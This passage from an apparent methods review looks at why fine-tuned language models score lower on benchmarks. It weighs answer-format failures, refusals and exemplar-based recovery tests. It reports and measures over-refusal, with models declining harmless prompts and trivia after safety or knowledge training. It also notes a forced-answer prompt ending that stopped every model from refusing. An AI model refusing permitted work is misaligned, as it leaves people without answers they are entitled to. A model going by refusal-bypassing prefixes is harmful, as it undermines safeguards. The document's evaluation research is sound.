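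They also report that Gpt-OSS left the line out of about a third of its maths answers but around 80% of its answers in commonsense and logic, which they call open-form domains. A maths solution usually ends with a short number, whereas a discussion of a story or a set of rules can end in prose without clearly stating a choice. This pattern suggests a format problem, because there is no obvious reason for weaker reasoning to show up most where answers are hardest to write in a fixed form. *General-Reasoner* (2025) likewise found that a rule-based checker rejected right answers most often when they were lists or pieces of text. The checker could also fail on multiple-choice questions if the model described an option instead of giving its letter.

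### Two deficits that did not survive a control

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a commonsense deficit of 3.0 points in all 12 fine-tuned models they compared, which looked like forgetting. When they asked the same 300 questions again and told the models to reply with only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew their claim.

The twelve-out-of-twelve result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the fine-tuned models are all compared with the score of the same starting model. If that model did unusually well on these questions, they will all appear to have lost something. The reversal is also weak evidence of an improvement, since 1.7 points on 300 questions is about five answers.

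The other deficit appeared in an early run, where a fine-tuned model scored 17.5 points lower when reasoning in Greek than in English. The researchers traced this gap to an easier mix of questions on the English side. When they used the same questions, required the answers in the same language, and varied only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, well within chance.

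### Does format explain the loss?

Restricting the score to readable answers can introduce the same kind of error, because it also changes the mix of questions. The 92.2% for Gpt-OSS covers only the 65% of maths questions on which it wrote the line. The starting model might have scored even higher on those questions. To match the starting model overall, the fine-tuned model would have to be right on about 88% of the questions where the line was missing, and the scorer's search of the remaining text found right answers to only about 42% of them. (Both figures follow from the table: answers with the line contribute 60.0 of the 74.6 points, which leaves 14.6 for the rest.)

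In commonsense, 83.5% of the answers lacked the line, but by the same calculation the scorer still marked about 52% of them right, not far below the 60.2% for answers that had it. Missing lines were much more common in commonsense than in maths but lowered accuracy less. This explains why the repair restored most of the missing lines without raising commonsense accuracy, which went from 53.7% to 53.3%. The repaired model is still ten points below the starting model, and format can account for little of that gap. The argument from open-form domains also looks weaker, because the largest loss of accuracy was in maths, where the model kept to the format most often.

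A missing line may also mean that the response contained no answer. Of the repaired model's maths answers without a line, the scorer marked only about 3% right. Some of these responses may have run out of space, since Greek takes more than twice as many tokens per word as English, so a fixed length limit cuts it off sooner. The Qwen starting model scored 20.8% with a limit of 1,536 tokens, failing to reach a final answer on 670 of 1,000 questions, and 77.2% with a limit of 4,096. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) lists the length limit as one reason its program could not read 17% of responses. Evaluators should count unfinished responses separately from completed answers in the wrong form.

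For Qwen, Kirouane and Petrocheilos report both models' accuracy on readable answers alone. On this measure, the maths deficit falls from 9.6 points to 0.2, but the commonsense deficit falls only from 6.6 to 4.0. They later trained the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded right answers, writing the requested line and finishing within the limit. The share of answers missing that line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2%, about halfway back to the starting model's 80.6%. A control trained on random rewards barely changed. Format probably explains at most half of this model's deficit, because the rewards for right answers may also have improved its reasoning. Both changes are smaller than the range the researchers had found between seeds.

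The older Nemotron model is the clearest counterexample. Its maths accuracy fell from 86.6% to 71.5%, even though it left out the answer line less often after fine-tuning (1.7% of the time, down from 8.3%). Even if every answer without that line had been right, at least 13 points of the loss would still be unexplained. The scorer could also have misread answers in lines that it did find, though misreading Greek numbers on the Qwen model lowered that model's score by less than half a point. This was a single training run, so the same training might not always cause such a large loss.

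Scores also fell on some log-likelihood tests, which a missing line can't directly affect. The four models' average scores on these tests stayed within about four points of where they started, but some individual scores moved in opposite directions. The repaired Gpt-OSS fell from 55.5% to 45.4% on a Greek version of MMLU but rose from 42.9% to 52.1% on a Greek version of HellaSwag, a commonsense test. On the English MMLU, Gpt-OSS and both Nemotron models lost between 5 and 9 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute Gpt-OSS's losses before the repair mainly to format, because adding the 2% of examples recovered 4.1 of the 7.3 points lost on the Greek tests and all of the English loss. The examples may have changed how the model ranks answer options, but the model could not have gained these points by writing more readable answers.

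The letter-only test removes the reasoning as well as the format problem. The Qwen starting model typically wrote about 1,000 words before answering, and one of its fine-tuned versions wrote about 150, so limiting both to a single letter takes more reasoning away from the starting model. Equal scores therefore suggest that the two models know about as much, but the fine-tuned one could still be worse at reasoning at length. On logic questions, the letter-only prompt reduced the starting model to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so a comparison there could show no loss even if fine-tuning had destroyed the skill.

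Giving the options can also make questions easier. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) cites work in which models answered a considerable number of questions correctly when shown only the options. A model that can no longer recall a fact might still recognise it in a list.

### Is following a format a skill?

A model that stops following format instructions has arguably lost something useful, since an unreadable answer is as useless as a wrong one to software that reads the output. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this loss as forgetting. In one of its examples, fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy in maths from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped keeping to the requested format, so a user who needs both gained little.

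Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important capability, but argue that it should not affect measurements of knowledge or reasoning. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) examines 187 responses in which a model did a task correctly but broke a formatting instruction that it had followed when given the instruction alone. An evaluator who used a single accuracy figure would count these as failures at the task. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting format compliance separately, or by letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards.

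Even the loss of format-following may be a change in behaviour. Before its repair, Gpt-OSS left out the requested line on only about 5% of English questions, compared with 35% of Greek maths questions. The fine-tuned Qwen model left it out of 24% of its Greek answers when it reasoned first, but only 1.1% when Kirouane and Petrocheilos accidentally ran it with reasoning switched off. Although both models could still write the line, they often left it out after reasoning in Greek. Someone deciding whether to use either model for Greek reasoning would still have to count those failures.

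## How much of the drop is refusal?

When a model refuses a question, better extraction cannot recover an answer. GPT-4 became more likely to refuse sensitive questions in 2023, but models also refuse ordinary questions about law and trivia.

### Three ways of not answering

A model may decline to answer because the request looks harmful (a safety refusal), say that it doesn't know, or ask for clarification, such as which of two politicians with the same name the question means. A scorer that looks for a letter or a name marks all three replies wrong because it finds neither.

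A safety refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. An "I don't know" reply may be accurate, in which case zero is the right score for knowledge, although most users would prefer it to an invented answer. A request for clarification scores zero because a benchmark normally allows only one reply.

Safety refusals and admissions of ignorance also involve similar activity inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts. One set might ask for the phone number of a fictional character, which nobody can know, and that of a private individual, which a model shouldn't give out, along with an answerable version of each. They found a direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting the model's internal activity on the answerable version from its activity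 on the refused one. In six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). A simple classifier trained on safety refusals could also tell unknowable questions from answerable ones with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unknowable questions did much worse on safety refusals, with 58–63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

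Training a model to refuse for one reason can make it refuse more often for another. When Son and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only to admit ignorance, the share of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that it refused rose from 26% to 60%. Training on safety data alone made all three of their models decline more trivia questions. The wording of a refusal therefore doesn't reliably show which part of the training caused it.

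### Counting refusals

The simplest method is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This misses evasive replies that use other words, and may count "Unfortunately, the answer is B" as a refusal. In *SafeLawBench*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first searched each reply for the chosen option. If they found none, they asked GPT-4o whether the model had refused. This helps to separate refusals from format failures, but they told GPT-4o to count any reply that doesn't attempt to choose an option as a refusal, which includes requests for clarification.

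Some replies fall between refusal and compliance. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used another language model as a judge to detect "pseudo-compliance", meaning replies that partly refuse or are excessively cautious. The judge's labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An evaluator can also force the model to choose an answer. When Cao and colleagues ended their prompts with "Sure, here is the answer:" and the marker for the answer, none of the models refused. The researchers treat this as a safety weakness, but an evaluator can use the same prompt ending to see how many of the declined questions the model can get right.

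Some of those answers will be lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the declined questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, the share it gets right is

r = k + (1 − k) / m, so k = (r − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

A model forced to answer four-option questions would get 40% right if it could identify the answer to only 20% of them and guessed at random on the rest. A model that scores 40% may be able to identify even fewer, because it can often rule out one or two options on the others. A fair comparison requires testing the original model with the same forced prompt on the same questions.

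Log-likelihood scoring is another check, because refusals can't affect it directly. If the drop is just as large with this method as with generated text, refusals probably aren't the main cause. If the drop disappears, the cause may be refusals, format failures or a change in the written reasoning, and the evaluator has to label the replies to find out which. Guo and colleagues' warning about low combined probabilities applies here too, since a model that is almost certain to begin with "I'm sorry" leaves little probability for the answer options.

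### Refusals on legal questions

SafeLawBench contains 24,860 multiple-choice questions about the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. Cao and colleagues tested 20 models on it. Vicuna-7B declined the most questions, 721, or 2.9%. Its accuracy was 45.1%, and would have been only 48.0% if it had answered all of those questions correctly.

Because this was the highest count, refusals can't have lowered any model's score by more than 2.9 points in the test without exemplars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 had the next most refusals, yet they scored 80.5% and 79.7%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.3%, and refusals can explain only a small part of its 15-point gap to Claude, although Cao and colleagues link its weaker score to them.

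Vicuna-7B's refusals were most common in the three largest categories: national security and public safety, housing and property, and legal rights and obligations. Cao and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the last of these because it covers so much law. However, the three categories contain about two thirds of the questions, so a model that refused questions at random would produce a similar pattern. Refusal rates within each category would be more informative than counts.

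Adding one exemplar to the prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.3% to 68.7%, which Cao and colleagues suggest may be due to fewer refusals. But the model had declined fewer than 721 questions before, so refusals can't account for the whole gain, even if all its new answers were right. Refusal rates for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B stayed steady, and their accuracy changed by less than half a point.

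In Cao and colleagues' detailed results, Claude fell from 80.5% to 78.1% with one exemplar and Vicuna-7B fell from 45.1% to 37.0%, although they write that every model improved. Vicuna-7B also refused more often when it had exemplars, so adding them does not reliably remove refusals.

With a second exemplar, Claude refused far less often and its accuracy rose to 81.5%. Cao and colleagues thought accuracy should have risen more given the number of new answers, and concluded that those answers were wrong. They may be right, but the second exemplar could also have changed Claude's answers to questions it was already attempting. Only a question-by-question comparison would show whether the new answers were wrong.

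### Training two kinds of refusal in both orders

Before studying the internal directions, Son and colleagues trained models to show both kinds of refusal. They started from three instruction-tuned models and used SFT on two datasets. The knowledge data trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, and the safety data trains it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that resemble them. They trained each model on the two datasets in both orders.

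The figures in the table are percentages. TriviaQA is a set of open trivia questions. The last column shows the refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of whether models refuse requests that only sound dangerous.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, starting model | 62.9 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 19.8 | 17.2 | 26.4 |
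| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 | 66.6 | 57.5 | 12.0 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 | 35.3 | 42.2 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, starting model | 69.0 | 62.6 | 45.3 | 30.3 | 24.5 | 35.3 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 70.5 | 70.1 | 44.8 | 11.6 | 43.6 | 18.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 61.5 | 60.2 | 41.1 | 15.3 | 43.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, starting model | 71.2 | 47.6 | 68.2 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 82.8 |
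| Knowledge, then safety | 69.6 | 51.8 | 67.5 | 8.8 | 23.7 | 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 60.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 | 11.5 | 44.9 | 84.2 |

When safety training came last, MMLU accuracy stayed within about 1.6 points of the starting model's. When knowledge training came last, it fell by 7.5 to 16.3 points, and Llama also lost 30 points on GSM8K. Son and colleagues describe this as a reduction in general capability, but for MMLU and GSM8K they report only accuracy, not how often the models refused. A model that declines half of all trivia questions and three quarters of harmless prompts may well have declined many of the questions on those tests.

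The TriviaQA results are more informative because they separate wrong answers from refusals. In Gemma with knowledge training last, refusals rose by 32.7 points, while right answers fell by 24.6 and wrong ones by 8.1. Right answers made up about 75% of the net loss of answers. They had made up 78% of the answers Gemma gave before training, so the new refusals removed right and wrong answers almost in proportion, as if the model had declined at random. In Qwen with safety training last, by contrast, refusals rose by 19 points but right answers fell by only 0.4.

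The refusals look random, which suggests that Gemma could still have answered many of the questions it declined. But the totals would look the same if it had lost many facts and was correctly declining questions it could no longer answer. These measures can't separate suppressed answers from lost ones in the models that had knowledge training last. The direct test would be to force those models to answer the questions they declined.

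The evidence is better for the other order, because Son and colleagues also tested models that had only the knowledge training. That training cut Gemma's TriviaQA accuracy from 68.2% to 53.3%, but the models that then had safety training scored 67.5%. The safety data is unlikely to have taught Gemma thousands of trivia answers, so most of the 15-point drop probably came from suppression rather than lost knowledge. Llama's GSM8K score also fell, from 65.5% to 42.3%, and recovered to 66.6% after safety training. The safety data includes structured reasoning, which may have helped with maths, but it is unlikely to have fully retaught a lost skill.

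### Where refusal explains little

Kim and Kim changed how often models refused without much effect on their average benchmark scores. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. Each safety answer had two parts, a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and an explanation of the danger. They trained separate models on the refusal alone, the explanation alone, or both.

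| Safety answers contain | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless prompts answered | Six-benchmark average | MMLU | Mistral-7B: harmless prompts answered | Six-benchmark average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 48% | 53.9% | 50.7% | 56% | 46.2% | 43.6% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 53.3% | 46.5% | 75% | 47.7% | 50.9% |
| Both | 39% | 54.1% | 52.3% | 49% | 47.1% | 46.6% |

Models trained on both parts often refused harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon. Dropping the stock refusal raised Llama's answer rate on harmless XSTest prompts by 32 points but changed its benchmark average by less than one point.

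MMLU scores vary more than the averages, by 5.8 points across the three Llama models and 7.3 across the three Mistral models. Refusal doesn't explain these differences well. In both families, the explanation-only model answered more harmless prompts than the other two, but it had the lowest MMLU score for Llama and the highest for Mistral. Variation between training runs or in answer format could be responsible. Kim and Kim's comparison shows that the wording of safety answers had little effect on the average, but it includes no model without safety training, so it can't show whether safety training itself lowers scores.

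Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, report that general capabilities held up and over-refusal on XSTest stayed near zero after a staged form of DPO, across three model families and three seeds. They sorted pairs of safe and unsafe answers from easy to hard, according to how closely the model's own reply already resembled the safe one. They then trained in three stages, each time using the latest model as the reference model.

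A low refusal rate on XSTest doesn't show that the model answered every MMLU question, so refusal could still explain part of a fall in its MMLU score. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, and even a model that refused none of them could have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2% on prompts of that kind (the upper 95% confidence limit). Refusals at that rate could lower a benchmark score by about a point.

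More importantly, XSTest checks whether alarming words trigger a safety refusal, whereas a benchmark trivia question may lead a model to say that it doesn't know. In Son and colleagues' results, safety training alone reduced Llama's refusals on the harmless XSTest prompts from 26.4% to 12.4% but raised its refusals on TriviaQA from 17.2% to 32.3%. Qwen's refusals fell from 35.3% to 20.4% on XSTest and rose from 24.5% to 40.0% on TriviaQA. An evaluator who looked only at XSTest would have concluded that both models had become more willing to answer.

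Safety refusals can also depend on particular words. In another of Kim and Kim's experiments, a Llama model was trained on data in which the stock refusal appeared only in answers to requests containing the word "shoot". It then answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, compared with 88% for the explanation-only model, and did about as well as before on prompts about killing or drugs. A general over-refusal test could easily miss a problem confined to one subject in a benchmark, so the evaluator needs to count refusals in the benchmark replies.

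### When "I don't know" is an improvement

A model that declines more often may have become better calibrated, meaning that its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. Accuracy alone can't show this, because it scores a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance. Evaluators should report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, together with its accuracy on those questions. The table gives both, calculated from Son and colleagues' results. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google.

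| Model and test | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Right out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen on TriviaQA, starting model | 75.5% | 59.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen on TriviaQA, knowledge then safety | 56.4% | 79.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama on Natural Questions, starting model | 68.6% | 38.7% | 26.5% |
| Llama on Natural Questions, safety then knowledge | 18.5% | 48.8% | 9.0% |

Fine-tuning looks like a clear improvement for Qwen, which gave almost as many right answers as before and far fewer wrong ones. If the starting model had withheld only wrong answers until its coverage fell to 56.4%, its accuracy would have been 80.2%, barely above the fine-tuned model's.

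Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered also rose, by 10 points, but it answered fewer than one question in five and gave only about a third as many right answers as before. That accuracy figure alone would suggest improvement, but a model can nearly always raise it by answering only the easiest questions.

A fairer comparison gives both models the same coverage. The evaluator ranks the starting model's answers by that model's confidence and removes the least confident ones until as many remain as the fine-tuned model gave. If the two sets of answers are then equally accurate, training has probably made the model more cautious without making it better at recognising its own mistakes.

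The extra caution is worthwhile only if wrong answers do enough harm. On TriviaQA, Llama with knowledge training last gave 20.9 points fewer right answers than the starting model and 11.5 points fewer wrong ones. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, that trade is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With safety training last, Llama gave 5.6 points fewer right answers and 7.7 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only three quarters as much harm as a right one does good.

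## What does changing only the worked examples in the prompt show?

The same set of replies can contain refusals, unreadable answers and shortened reasoning, and sorting them by hand is slow. Worked examples can affect all three, because they show the model that it should answer, in what form, and with how much working. An evaluator can therefore run the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions with the same scorer, change only the examples, and see how much of the drop in score disappears. Each model's weights stay the same between runs, so any ability that reappears was either still in the model or came from the examples, and the main difficulty is telling which.

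### Five prompts for the same question

| Exemplars in the prompt | What it suggests if the drop shrinks |
|---|---|
| None | (This run measures the drop.) |
| Form only, with the content blanked out | The model kept the ability but needed to see how to present an answer |
| Real questions with random answers | It needed to see the kind of question and the possible answers, and did not learn the right ones from the prompt |
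| Correct exemplars, in one block of text before the question | It kept the ability, or the exemplars taught it |
| The same correct exemplars, as earlier turns of a chat | The same; any difference from the row above comes from the layout |

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, made form-only exemplars for mathematics by replacing the question and the worked solution with "xxx" and keeping the closing phrase "So the answer is". Such exemplars can't teach arithmetic, so if they restore a score, the model must have kept the skill. If they don't, the odd blocks of "xxx" may simply have confused the model.

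Giving the exemplars random answers is safer than giving them consistently wrong ones. Swapping every exemplar's answer in a yes-or-no task demonstrates a rule of giving the opposite answer. A model that picks up this rule will score badly because it learned from the prompt.

The conditions are most useful together. If correct exemplars restore the score but blanked exemplars and ones with random answers don't, the model needed something in the content, but this test can't show whether the exemplars reminded it of a skill or taught it one. If no exemplars help, the model may have lost the ability, or it may have become worse at using exemplars.

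### The recovery share

Let B be the original model's accuracy and F the fine-tuned model's, with the subscript 0 for no exemplars and k for k exemplars. The recovery share R is the fraction of the zero-shot gap that disappears when both models get the exemplars:

R = [(B₀ − F₀) − (Bₖ − Fₖ)] / (B₀ − F₀)

An invented case shows how it works.

| | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Gap | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
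| No exemplars | 78% | 57% | 21 points | – |
| Blanked exemplars | 79% | 72% | 7 points | 14/21 = 0.67 |
| Full exemplars | 80% | 76% | 4 points | 17/21 = 0.81 |

Full worked examples remove 17 of the 21 points. Blanked examples remove 14, so the 3-point difference may come from what the model learned from the examples' content.

The original model has to receive the same exemplars, because they may help it too. Comparing the fine-tuned model's 76% with the original's zero-shot 78% would have given a recovery share of 19/21, or 0.90. The error can be much larger. If exemplars raised both models by 10 points, to 88% and 67%, the gap would still be 21 points and R would be zero, but comparing 67% with the old 78% would suggest that nearly half the loss had been recovered.

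R is also unreliable when the zero-shot gap is small, because we divide by that gap. If each gap has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the 0.81 in the table runs from 0.71 to 0.90 (by Fieller's method, a standard one for ratios). If a gap of 3 points had shrunk to 1, R would be 0.67, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.36. Li and Ni prove that a similar calculation, dividing a correlation by estimated reliabilities, has an infinite mean squared error because an estimate is sometimes just above zero. They propose dividing only when the reliabilities pass a significance test. An evaluator can likewise calculate R only when the zero-shot gap is clearly larger than the noise.

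### What a model takes from exemplars

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) altered worked examples in different ways to find out which parts mattered. They tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on up to 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with answers chosen at random from the permitted options lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points. In a smaller set of experiments, models still scored significantly higher with examples whose answers were all wrong than with no examples, although the wrong answers lowered one model's classification score by nearly 10 points.

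Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the questions with random sentences from elsewhere, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. Using random English words as the answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer from the question in the usual way. Examples with only questions, or only answers, did about as badly as no examples, or worse. The models apparently used the examples to learn what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and the question-and-answer format. They relied mostly on their earlier training to match questions with the right answers.

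These results come from older models and tasks with a fixed set of answers, and Min and colleagues cite later work that limits how far they apply. Consistently reversing the answers in the examples substantially hurt performance in classification. In mathematics, performance fell a lot when the examples used reasoning from a different question, but less than one might expect when they contained wrong equations.

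Format also matters when the worked examples come from another subject. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that multiple-choice examples about everyday knowledge helped considerably with multiple-choice arithmetic, but much less with arithmetic problems that had no answer options. A plain instruction to reason step by step worked better than these examples in both cases. This suggests adding a sixth condition with the instruction but no examples, since it may recover the score while giving the model less to learn from.

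Cheng and colleagues studied the same question in newer instruction-tuned models, mainly on GSM8K. Widely used scoring programs took the last number in a reply as the answer, although the zero-shot prompt told the model to put its answer in a box. Exemplars raised accuracy under that scorer, but the zero-shot prompt did best after the researchers corrected the scorer to read the box. The exemplars had mainly taught the models to end their replies in a way the program could read. Accuracy under the old scorer fell step by step as the researchers blanked out more of each exemplar, and returned to the zero-shot level when they also blanked out the closing phrase.

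With the corrected scorer, exemplars could raise accuracy only by improving the reasoning. They did little or nothing for strong models such as Qwen2.5-72B, but significantly raised the accuracy of weaker or older models such as Llama-3.2-1B and Llama 2 7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models lack reasoning patterns that newer ones acquired in training, and that the exemplars supply the missing steps. If so, an evaluator should be more suspicious when exemplars restore a weak model's accuracy, because they are more likely to have provided reasoning the model lacked.

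They also compared the errors of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, under two prompts. It got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong under both prompts. Adding exemplars corrected half of the original errors and introduced almost as many new ones. So when exemplars correct half of a fine-tuned model's new errors, this isn't necessarily a recovery. The evaluator also has to count the questions that go wrong only with exemplars, and measure how much the original model's answers change between the two prompts.

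### The same exemplars in two layouts

Chat users normally write one message at a time, whereas the classic few-shot prompt puts several solved questions and the new one into a single block of text. Li and Ni's main experiments used the single block, the layout in which Llama-3.2-3B did so badly. In a further test on ARC-Easy, they gave four models the same two solved examples as earlier chat turns, in which the user asked each question and the assistant replied with the answer letter. The table shows accuracy under each of four wordings of the instructions, with the answer options in their original order.

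| Model and exemplars | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.3% | 88.2% |
| Two in a block | 78.2% | 75.2% | 77.5% | 36.6% |
| Two as chat turns | 89.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, none | 48.9% | 67.9% | 69.3% | 67.1% |
| Two in a block | 26.8% | 32.2% | 40.5% | 34.3% |
| Two as chat turns | 74.1% | 71.9% | 73.5% | 73.0% |
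| Qwen2.5-0.5B, none | 70.4% | 65.3% | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Two in a block | 51.4% | 46.3% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| Two as chat turns | 73.1% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| Falcon3-3B, none | 86.3% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Two in a block | 87.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| Two as chat turns | 88.1% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 88.2% |

With the block under the fourth wording, Llama-3.2-3B scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The low score can't reflect a loss of knowledge, because the model was the same in every run.

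Li and Ni used log-likelihood scoring, so format failures can't explain the drop either. The block changed which letter had the highest likelihood. One likely reason is that these models' fine-tuning data often contained a question followed by an assistant's answer, but rarely several solved questions inside one user message. But Falcon3-3B, also a chat model, handled the block without trouble.

All four models are instruction-tuned releases, and the test doesn't compare them with their base versions, so it can't show how much capability fine-tuning removed. It does show how the exemplar design can mislead an evaluator. Suppose the base version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 85% with the block. The tuned version averages 67% with it, so an evaluator who tried only that layout would report an 18-point loss and might add that even exemplars had failed to recover the ability.

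Switching everything to chat turns could instead be unfair to the base model. Running both models in both layouts avoids guessing which layout is fairer. The evaluator can then report results for each layout separately, or use a separate set of questions to pick the better layout for each model and compare the models in those layouts. The same choice arises with models trained for a field such as medicine, which researchers test with both chat and few-shot prompts.

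The chat exemplars also made Llama-3.2-1B much less sensitive to wording. Its scores varied by 20 points across wordings in the zero-shot setting, but by only about 2 with the exemplars as chat turns. With the first wording, the exemplars raised its score by 25 points. A zero-shot score of 48.9% would have been a poor estimate of what this model can do, even as the baseline for a study of forgetting.

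### Base and tuned models on GSM8K

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of eight models on GSM8K, with no worked examples in the prompt and with eight. The scores are pass@20, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of 20 attempts. The last column is the recovery share, calculated from the paper's figures.

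| Model | Base, none | Tuned, none | Base, eight | Tuned, eight | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 58.2% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 0.88 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9% | 67.6% | 97.9% | 95.8% | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7% | 67.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7% | 67.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6% | 69.9% | 97.1% | 95.8% | 0.95 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 90.1% | 0.78 |
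| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 2.55 |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% | 61.9% | 73.9% | 81.3% | – |

The largest zero-shot gap, 32.67 points for Llama3-70B, shrinks to 3.86 when the prompt includes worked examples. Most of the change comes from the tuned model, which gains 33 points while the base model gains less than 5. For the two larger Qwen models, the tuned version overtakes the base model, so R exceeds 1. The R of 2.55 for Qwen3-0.6B is meaningless because the gap it divides by is only 1.7 points. R is also not useful for Llama-3B, because its tuned version was already ahead without worked examples.

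Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on worked examples to reason well. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that tuned models could reason well without examples but had trouble with the zero-shot prompt, which required them to return their reasoning and answer in JSON, a strict data format. The base models did not have to use JSON, and a small language model extracted their answers.

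The researchers also generated the 20 attempts differently for base and tuned models. For the base models, they forced a different first token in each attempt, chosen from the most probable ones, which produces varied solutions. For the tuned models, they sampled 20 times at a temperature of 0.05. A model then almost always picks its most probable next token, so the attempts would have been nearly identical. A base model therefore had up to 20 different tries at each problem, while a tuned model had little more than one. The varied attempts could also hide any trouble that base models had with the zero-shot prompt, since only one attempt had to succeed.

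So the 32.67 points don't measure what tuning did to Llama3-70B. The tuned model's rise from 58% to 92% is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the base model. Eight school problems probably didn't teach a 70-billion-parameter model to solve a third of the benchmark, so tuning had probably left most of that ability in place.

High scores also make recovery look more complete than it is. With eight worked examples, nearly all the large models score above 90%, which leaves little room for a gap between the base and tuned versions. Llama3-70B has a recovery share of 0.88, but its tuned version fails on 8.5% of the problems, compared with 4.6% for the base model. A harder test might show a larger gap.

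Tuning doesn't always lower scores. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the base and tuned versions of several models on a different benchmark, which tests knowledge of how things are distributed in the real world. The tuned version did at least as well in every model family, and on several tasks the score rose from zero. The base models could have scored zero there because their answers were in the wrong form.

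### Medical and altered problems

Adding worked examples to the prompt did not close every gap that Munjal and colleagues found. They compared prompts with no worked example to prompts with one on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations.

| Model | Base, none | Tuned, none | Base, one | Tuned, one | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 51.7% | 44.9% | 61.6% | 42.5% | −1.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2% | 70.1% | 89.4% | 74.8% | −1.4 |
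| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 60.2% | 79.1% | 76.2% | 0.7 |

For the first two models, the worked example more than doubled the gap. If tuned models needed only to see the format, the gap should have shrunk, as it did for Qwen3-14B. A clinical calculation often depends on a specific formula or scoring rule, so a worked example may supply useful content. The two base models gained 10 and 13 points, while the tuned Llama lost 2. The tuned Llama may have lost some medical knowledge, become worse at learning from the prompt, or received the example in a layout that didn't suit it, like the smaller Llama models in Li and Ni's test.

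Parts of the MedCalc results look like copying errors, so these figures need some caution. The base Qwen3-0.6B with one exemplar has the same score in each of the seven categories as the base Qwen3-8B with none. Two other base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B, have identical zero-shot scores in six of the seven. The rows in the table above show no such duplication.

SmolLM-3B also shows that a recovery share can mislead even when the figures are right. The gap between its base and tuned models shrank from 22.6 points to 1.1, so R is 0.95. But the tuned model gained only 4.5 points, and the rest of the change came from the base model's score falling by 17. Anyone who reports R should therefore also give the four scores used to calculate it.

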